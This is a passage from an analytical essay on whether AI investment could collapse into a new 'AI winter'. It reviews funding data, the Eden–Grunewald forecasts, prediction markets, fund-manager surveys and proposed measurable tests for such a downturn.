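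Cahn doubts that many investors will be there to buy. Many venture funds spent their whole budget in 2026, as they did in 2021, and the pension funds and endowments that supply their money have also spent more than they intended. He invests in start-ups himself, so he knows these funds well, but he could benefit if other investors became more cautious and start-ups became cheaper.

His argument works best for start-ups that need the computing to serve their customers. A start-up that uses most of its chips to train models could stop training and keep selling the models it already had, at least until its customers found something better. One that rents models from Anthropic or OpenAI could switch to a cheaper model or limit heavy users. A neo-cloud's creditors would probably rather rent out its chips cheaply than leave them idle, and the lower prices would also help start-ups.

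Even a large wave of failures needn't cause a winter by itself. Sharma expects a shake-out among about 70,000 AI start-ups, with a few survivors carrying the technology forward. But the start-ups buy tokens from the labs and computing power from the cloud companies, so if thousands of them closed at once, those suppliers would lose revenue just when investors were looking for signs of weakness.

### Research budgets and staff

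A lab that runs short of money can cut research before it cuts anything its customers would notice. Anthropic shouldn't have to cut research soon, given its savings and its new $79 billion. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it still needs investors to cover its losses. The hyperscalers could pay for research out of other profits, but one trying to meet its lease payments might choose not to.

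The last step would be for people to leave AI along with the money. Of the 914 AI companies in Huxiu's study, 97 have lost their independence since 2023, by failing or selling up. Larger companies took over 70 per cent of them, including all six frontier labs in the group.

Companies that buy AI firms often mainly want the staff. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.ai and hired its founders. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Disney offered $20 million for it. Late investors can lose nearly everything in such a deal, while the researchers keep working in AI.

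People also move to whichever kind of AI is attracting funding. In Huxiu's data, 29 per cent of the founders of Chinese robotics companies came from companies in earlier AI booms, mostly in driverless cars, and their skills remained useful after funding for their old field collapsed.

This protection depends on buyers with money to spend. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Nvidia made three deals of this kind worth about $27 billion in total. If Nvidia and the hyperscalers all cut spending at the same time, far fewer failing start-ups would find a buyer. Researchers would then have to look for work elsewhere, as they did in the 1980s.

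### Whether governments would pay instead

Some optimists think governments would replace lost private money because no country wants to fall behind its rivals in AI. Huxiu's translation of Sharma describes the United States and China as competing for dominance, and AI has military uses. An article on interest.co.nz gives a version of this argument for computer chips, that governments will ultimately rescue them because they have national-security value.

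Governments would probably save some companies. The United States would be reluctant to let a large chipmaker such as Intel close, or to see a foreign buyer take over a leading lab. Replacing private investment in general would be much harder. Huxiu reports that the capital expenditure of the four largest companies equals 2.44 per cent of American output. If they halved it and the government made up the difference, its deficit would rise from a little over 6 per cent of output to more than 7. Sharma thinks governments already owe too much to offer a rescue, and extra borrowing could push up the interest rates that had caused the fall.

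A government could do more with loan guarantees, which cost it little unless borrowers default. Guarantees would address the fear that makes lenders withdraw. But American voters have just elected candidates whom investors expect to be tougher on data centres, so a large rescue is less likely.

State money can be important, as it is in China. Huxiu reports that Chinese AI companies raised about 308 billion yuan (about $46 billion) in the first half of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, and that much of the money in this boom comes from state funds and local industrial funds. But at that rate, the full-year total would be about $92 billion, only about an eighth of the four American companies' planned capital expenditure.

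Rivalry between states also failed to prevent an earlier winter. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped American AI research get funding in the 1980s, but DARPA moved money out of AI while the Japanese project was still running. Unlike Japan in the 1980s, China is a military rival of the United States, so American support might last longer this time. But that support might well go to weapons and chip factories, while research with no military use might lose its funding.

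### The funding record

Investors as a group have not abandoned AI in more than a decade. According to the Stanford AI Index figures that Huxiu uses, global private investment in AI fell 28 per cent, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, and then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest annual fall since 2013 was 22 per cent, in 2022.

Stanford revises these totals as it learns about more deals. Its 2022 report put private investment in 2021 at about $93.5 billion, well below the current figure, and its 2023 report put the 2022 fall at 26.7 per cent. The exact totals are uncertain, but neither the earlier nor the current estimate of the 2022 fall is close to 50 per cent.

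Huxiu's study suggests that total funding held up because growth in some segments of the industry offset steep falls in others. It compared each segment's funding with the year before and found a fall of more than half in 14 of 84 comparisons. Business automation software raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year for two years, a fall of 86 per cent. Medical AI fell by 75 per cent from its peak and computer vision by 67 per cent. Meanwhile, frontier labs' funding rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023.

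Funding sometimes recovered, too. Companies developing driverless cars raised $11.1 billion in 2021 and only $1.7 billion in 2023, but $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. On this evidence, investors who lose faith in one use of AI tend to put their money into another.

The record contains only twelve year-to-year comparisons, which is too few to show that this will always happen. Even with a 10 per cent chance of a halving each year, there would be about a 28 per cent chance of seeing none in twelve. The years also aren't independent, since nearly all belong to the same boom.

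The index also mainly counts investors buying stakes in private companies, so it leaves out the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, most borrowing, and money that companies raise after listing on a stock exchange. In 2025, the four largest companies' capital expenditure alone exceeded all the private investment in the index. A collapse in data-centre construction might therefore hardly appear in these figures at first.

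Moving money between segments has also become harder because one segment is now much larger than the others. In 2021 investors spread their money over business software, driverless cars, medicine and chips. In the first eleven months of 2026, according to Huxiu's data, frontier labs raised $294 billion, while driverless cars, AI chips and AI drug discovery together raised $43 billion. If the labs' funding fell by 75 per cent, as medical AI's did, they would lose about $220 billion a year. To make up for that loss, investors would have to put six times as much into the other three segments as they do now.

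## Forecasts and measurable tests

Most people who predict an AI winter, or rule one out, give neither a date nor a probability, so their claims are hard to disprove. A few have been more specific, and the dates for some of their forecasts have already passed.

### Eden and Grunewald

Early in 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that AI looked like a classic bubble and that another winter was on its way. He thought AI systems were too unreliable for most valuable work. Getting a system right 99.9 per cent of the time is much harder than getting it right 99 per cent of the time, and people had been expecting driverless cars for over a decade. He also expected little further improvement in AI, because progress in chips was slowing and the world's computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold. He doubted, too, that AI would make much money. His analysts estimated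 that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, which was far too much for a business like search.

Erich Grunewald, who did research on AI governance, replied that March. He put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 per cent, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. He admitted that he would probably lose his job in a winter, but said he would be relieved if one came because he thought the world was unprepared for very powerful AI.

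On reliability, Grunewald argued that people pay most attention to what AI has only just learned to do, which it does badly, and take its older abilities for granted. Two years earlier, GPT-3 had correctly sorted a list of ten single-digit numbers in at most two of fifty attempts. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five such lists and it sorted them all. He thought labs could make up for slower progress in chips by spending more. He also expected that within three to six years, running a model like GPT-3.5 would cost as little as a search.

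Grunewald's 5 per cent chance of a winter over nearly seven years is about 0.7 per cent a year, which is low by historical standards. By 2023 the field was 67 years old and most histories counted two winters, a rate of about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of one starting within seven years is about 19 per cent. If Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a winter, it is about 10 per cent. One or two events are very little to base a rate on, but they are enough that Grunewald needed good reasons to think AI had changed.

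### How their reasons have held up

Grunewald was right about costs, and even too cautious. The price of a given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs five times as much as a search would cost the same as a search in about eight months. But he was too optimistic about profits. He expected ChatGPT and many similar products to be profitable within a year or two, but OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This is partly because he looked mainly at the cost of running models, and OpenAI also spends heavily on training them.

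He also thought that investment in driverless cars had hardly fallen, and took this as a sign that AI could disappoint people without causing a winter. In Huxiu's data, funding for driverless cars fell by about 85 per cent between 2021 and 2023, so by his own definition that part of the industry did have a winter. It has since recovered completely. He was more accurate about Character.AI, which he named as an example of an overhyped company that might fail without harming the rest of the industry. It filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's record share sale.

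Eden's limit on computing power will soon be tested. Epoch AI's growth rates imply that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose roughly fortyfold between his thread and the middle of 2026. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 times its level at the time of the thread in the second half of 2027.

Grunewald thought that if a winter did come within a decade, one likely cause would be that scaling had stopped working. He imagined a GPT-5 that was trained with far more computing power and data but was not very impressive. Something close to this happened with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. No winter followed, because reinforcement learning was already producing better models.

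Another possible cause was that models would never cope well with problems unlike those in their training data. Grunewald could not easily tell whether this was already true, because the line between familiar and unfamiliar problems is blurry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the strong version of this worry very hard to defend, because there was no earlier proof for a model to learn from. Epoch AI's experiment, in which models mostly failed to invent a new training method, gives some support to a weaker version.

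His remaining cause was a shortage of good data. He cited a forecast that labs would run out of high-quality text in about 2024, and Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* connects the same shortage with fears of a "third AI winter". Text did become scarce. But Grunewald had suggested that labs could use AI to generate training data, and they now do something similar with reinforcement learning.

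All three of these causes concern the technology. Grunewald thought investors would keep backing AI even in a downturn if it showed good results, so he considered an economic crisis, restrictive laws or a war less likely to cause a winter. By the autumn of 2026 AI was showing extraordinary results, and investors were selling anyway because of debt, interest rates and an election. If his 5 per cent estimate proves too low, it may well be because of a cause he gave little weight.

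### Dated predictions and a bet

Several people have predicted a fall in AI spending too early. In August 2023 the partners of a small venture capital firm thought the wave of AI investment was ending, as Confino (2023) reported in Fortune. Private investment more than tripled over the next two years. Jander (2025), in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, expected capital spending to fall by 20 to 30 per cent in 2026, because spending usually returns to normal after a surge. The four largest companies planned to raise it by up to 80 per cent instead.

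Nnamdi Okike, an investor at 645 Ventures, has been more accurate so far. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as expecting markets to begin a reckoning with AI companies' business models by the end of the year and valuations to fall in 2027. The November falls fit the first part of his forecast.

A bet described by Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, shows how hard it is to write a fair test. (This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one, so he breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. At least two of these must happen for him to win:

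- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt first gave himself about a one in four chance of winning, then lowered it to one in eight. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4 per cent. Remmelt is almost certain to lose, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than forty times the annual threshold.

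But the result is a weak test of Remmelt's view, because the bet is entirely about revenue and he expects a crash by 2029 in which investment collapses while most customers keep paying. The two men had tried to agree on a measure of investment, but every measure they considered had flaws. A lab can raise a little extra money at any time, so the size of its latest funding round is a poor guide. Its executives will avoid selling shares at a lower price unless they are desperate, so its official valuation may stay high long after investors have lost confidence.

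### Prediction markets

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people bet real money on whether an event will happen, and the price of the bet serves as an estimate of its probability. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports that traders gave the bubble a 6 per cent chance of bursting by the end of 2026. The estimate dates from 10 October, four days after the Nasdaq's record and before the November falls.

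In April 2026, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave a 39 per cent chance that the AI bubble would pop before 2028. The bubble counts as popped if at least three AI stocks stay 30 per cent or more below their earlier peaks for three months in a row, or if AI venture funding and valuations are lower for two quarters in a row. In both cases, at least three major financial news outlets must also call it an AI crash, or something equivalent, and attribute it mainly to the AI industry. One trader was nervous about betting against this because a few outlets might declare the bubble over after a single shock like DeepSeek's. In March, a Manifold question about share prices in 2026 alone stood at 25 per cent.

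Forecasters have been much more confident about spending. In June, traders on Manifold gave an 87 per cent chance that the four largest companies would raise their capex by at least 30 per cent in 2026. In August FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance of a pullback in hyperscaler capex at 13 per cent. It didn't count cancelled projects as a pullback unless total spending plans also fell, because a company that can't get a permit in one place usually builds somewhere else.

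Metaculus, another forecasting site, showed a 70 per cent chance in June that the two largest labs' combined annualised revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about 67 per cent a year for four years to get there from about $130 billion now. Only nine people had made a forecast, so the figure is closer to a small group's opinion than to a market price.

### What fund managers expect

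Bank of America surveys professional investors every month. According to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026), 169 people who together manage $461 billion took part in the November survey. It ran from 6 to 12 November, starting the day after the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent.

A record net 38 per cent of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting, as Stringham (2026) reports in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*. "Net" means the share who thought companies were investing too much minus the share who thought they were investing too little. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that 52 per cent expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, while 16 per cent wanted companies to spend more. Hyperscalers' bonds were also seen by 38 per cent as the most likely starting point for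 a credit crisis. But only 3 per cent predicted a recession, and the managers held very little cash, so they were not preparing for a disaster.

The 52 per cent is the share of managers who expected a cut, not the probability of one. If every manager had put the chance of a cut at 55 per cent, all of them would have expected one and the figure would have been 100 per cent. A small cut at one company would also prove them right, even if the other hyperscalers spent more. The survey is therefore compatible with FutureSearch's 13 per cent forecast, which was for a broader pullback and came before the sell-off.

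The managers' worries also change quickly. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34 per cent named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23 per cent a month earlier. Rising bond yields were the most common answer in September and October, at over 30 per cent, but only 13 per cent chose them in November.

### Why share prices don't answer the question

Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so if those expectations were too high, a company's shares can halve even while it spends more on AI than ever. If Nvidia and two other AI companies don't recover from the autumn's falls within three months, they could meet Manifold's share-price condition, even though Anthropic held its record share sale during the sell-off.

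A winter could also begin during a stock market rally. Since so few fund managers want more capital spending, a hyperscaler that cut its AI budget might well see its shares rise, and others might then copy it.

Forecasts of share prices also move too quickly to tell us much about the next few years. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the chance of the S&P 500 passing 8,000 in 2026 fell from 72 per cent on 13 October to 6 per cent on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). Thoelcke's *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* (2026) reports that Polymarket's traders had predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares correctly nearly 79 per cent of the time, but missed the shares' fall in October.

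Even a reliable way of detecting bubbles would not show whether another AI winter is coming, because a technology can keep spreading after a bubble bursts. The internet did so after the dot-com crash, and few people call the years that followed an internet winter. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that economists at Cambridge and London Business School used a language model to look for signs of speculation in 170 years of articles from The Economist. Their index put the probability of a bubble at 97 per cent in September 2026, compared with 94 per cent before the dot-com crash. The economists warn that journalists often "cry wolf", though the index did pick out many real bubbles.

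### What a fall by half would mean

A forecast about investment, like Grunewald's, is more relevant, but the significance of a fall depends on the peak it is measured from. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capex for 2026, after about $410 billion in 2025. If they halved the 2026 figure in 2027, they would spend $370 billion, about 10 per cent less than in 2025, when hardly anyone thought AI was short of money.

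Halving capex would not even reduce the amount of equipment in use. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives figures for a similar group of companies. Suppose that everything they buy lasts five years. At the end of 2026 they would be using what they had bought since the start of 2022, which cost

159 + 154 + 241 + 416 + 777 = $1,747 billion.

If they then halved their spending to about $388 billion a year and never raised it again, by the end of 2031 they would be using equipment that had cost 5 × 388 = $1,940 billion. They would have more equipment than in 2026, and the newer chips would do more work per dollar. This example treats all capex as AI equipment, though some of it isn't. But the surge is so large that a more careful calculation would probably give a similar answer.

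It would still be a catastrophe for suppliers, because chipmakers and builders would lose about half of these companies' orders after planning for growth. Vanguard reports that analysts expect capex to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay near that level until 2030.

The result also depends on what counts as AI investment. LPL Financial's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide AI spending will be $2.59 trillion in 2026. A $370 billion cut would reduce that total by only 14 per cent if everything else stayed the same. Private investment in AI companies, however, could halve without any change in capex if the largest labs went public and no longer needed private investors.

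Grunewald's definition has no minimum duration. When a reader objected that the dot-com crash would have met it, Grunewald agreed that it was permissive; he had chosen it to be generous to Eden. Another forecaster puts the chance of an AI winter within five years at over 80 per cent, but requires the fall in investment and share prices to last only three months. The different definitions may explain much of the gap between 5 and 80 per cent.

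Duration matters because a one-year drop in spending can have harmless causes. Companies might be waiting for a new generation of chips or for delayed power stations. If capital spending fell from $740 billion to $370 billion and then rose to $800 billion, most people would remember the drop as one bad year. If it stayed near $370 billion, suppliers would close factories, lenders would stop funding the industry and students would choose other subjects.

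Staff numbers help identify an AI winter because spending can also fall when prices do. If chips cost half as much, companies could buy just as many for half the money and would have no reason to dismiss researchers. But labs may now hire fewer people because AI is doing more of the research, so a fall in hiring is a sign of a winter only if funding falls too. A reasonable test would require AI funding to stay at or below half its peak for two full years, and the number of people working in AI research to fall over the same period.

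### A test for each premise

Such a test takes years, but other measures could show much sooner whether the premises of the no-winter argument are failing. Some need careful definition.

- **Capex guidance** is what a company tells investors it plans to spend. Nvidia's sales are a useful check on it. Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025) asks forecasters for the first quarter in which those sales fall, up to the end of July 2027. A fall of 1 per cent would count, so this would be only an early warning.
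- **Chip rental prices** show whether there is more computing power than customers want. On 5 December, traders whose bets Macro Markets lists gave a 52 per cent chance that the average price of renting an H200, an older Nvidia chip, would be above $6.25 an hour in December. Rents for old chips also fall when better ones appear, so a fall is a bad sign mainly if it affects the newest chips too.
- **Free cash flow** at the labs should come from audited accounts.
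- **The renewal rate** should count each customer's spending only up to last year's level. Unlike net revenue retention, it then can't stay high because a few customers spend much more while the rest leave.
- **The gain per unit of computing power** is the rise in a broad measure of ability, such as Epoch AI's index, for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Labs rarely disclose how much they use, so outsiders have to estimate it.
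- **Research hiring** means the number of AI researchers whom companies and universities employ, or job advertisements where that number isn't available.

The thresholds in the table are matters of judgement.

| Premise | Against the no-winter claim | Against its critics | Where the data appear | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay enough | Anthropic has negative free cash flow for a year while its revenue grows by less than a quarter | Anthropic and OpenAI both have positive free cash flow for a year, with revenue growing by at least half | Anthropic's quarterly reports and audited accounts; for OpenAI, mostly leaks unless it goes public | Anthropic's 2026 accounts around March 2027 |
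| Broad use makes demand durable | Renewal rates fall below 70 per cent, and rents fall even for the newest chips | Renewal rates stay above 90 per cent in a downturn, and rents for older chips hold up | Rental price indices; renewal rates only if labs publish them | Rents now; renewals during 2027, as contracts from 2026 expire |
| AI keeps improving with scale | At several labs, two generations of models in a row gain less than half as much per unit of computing power as before | The gain holds steady for two more generations, including in work that is hard to check | Epoch AI and METR, using estimates of computing power | Weeks after each release; perhaps a year for two generations |
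| Funders won't withdraw | The four largest companies plan less capex for 2027 than for 2026, and research hiring falls | They plan more, and pay for most of it without borrowing | Company results; Stanford's AI Index for hiring | Capex plans in early 2027; hiring data in the spring |

The hyperscalers' capital spending plans will probably come first, when the companies report results in late January and February. Even if those plans show a cut by half, nobody could confirm a two-year fall until the companies report their 2028 spending in early 2029.
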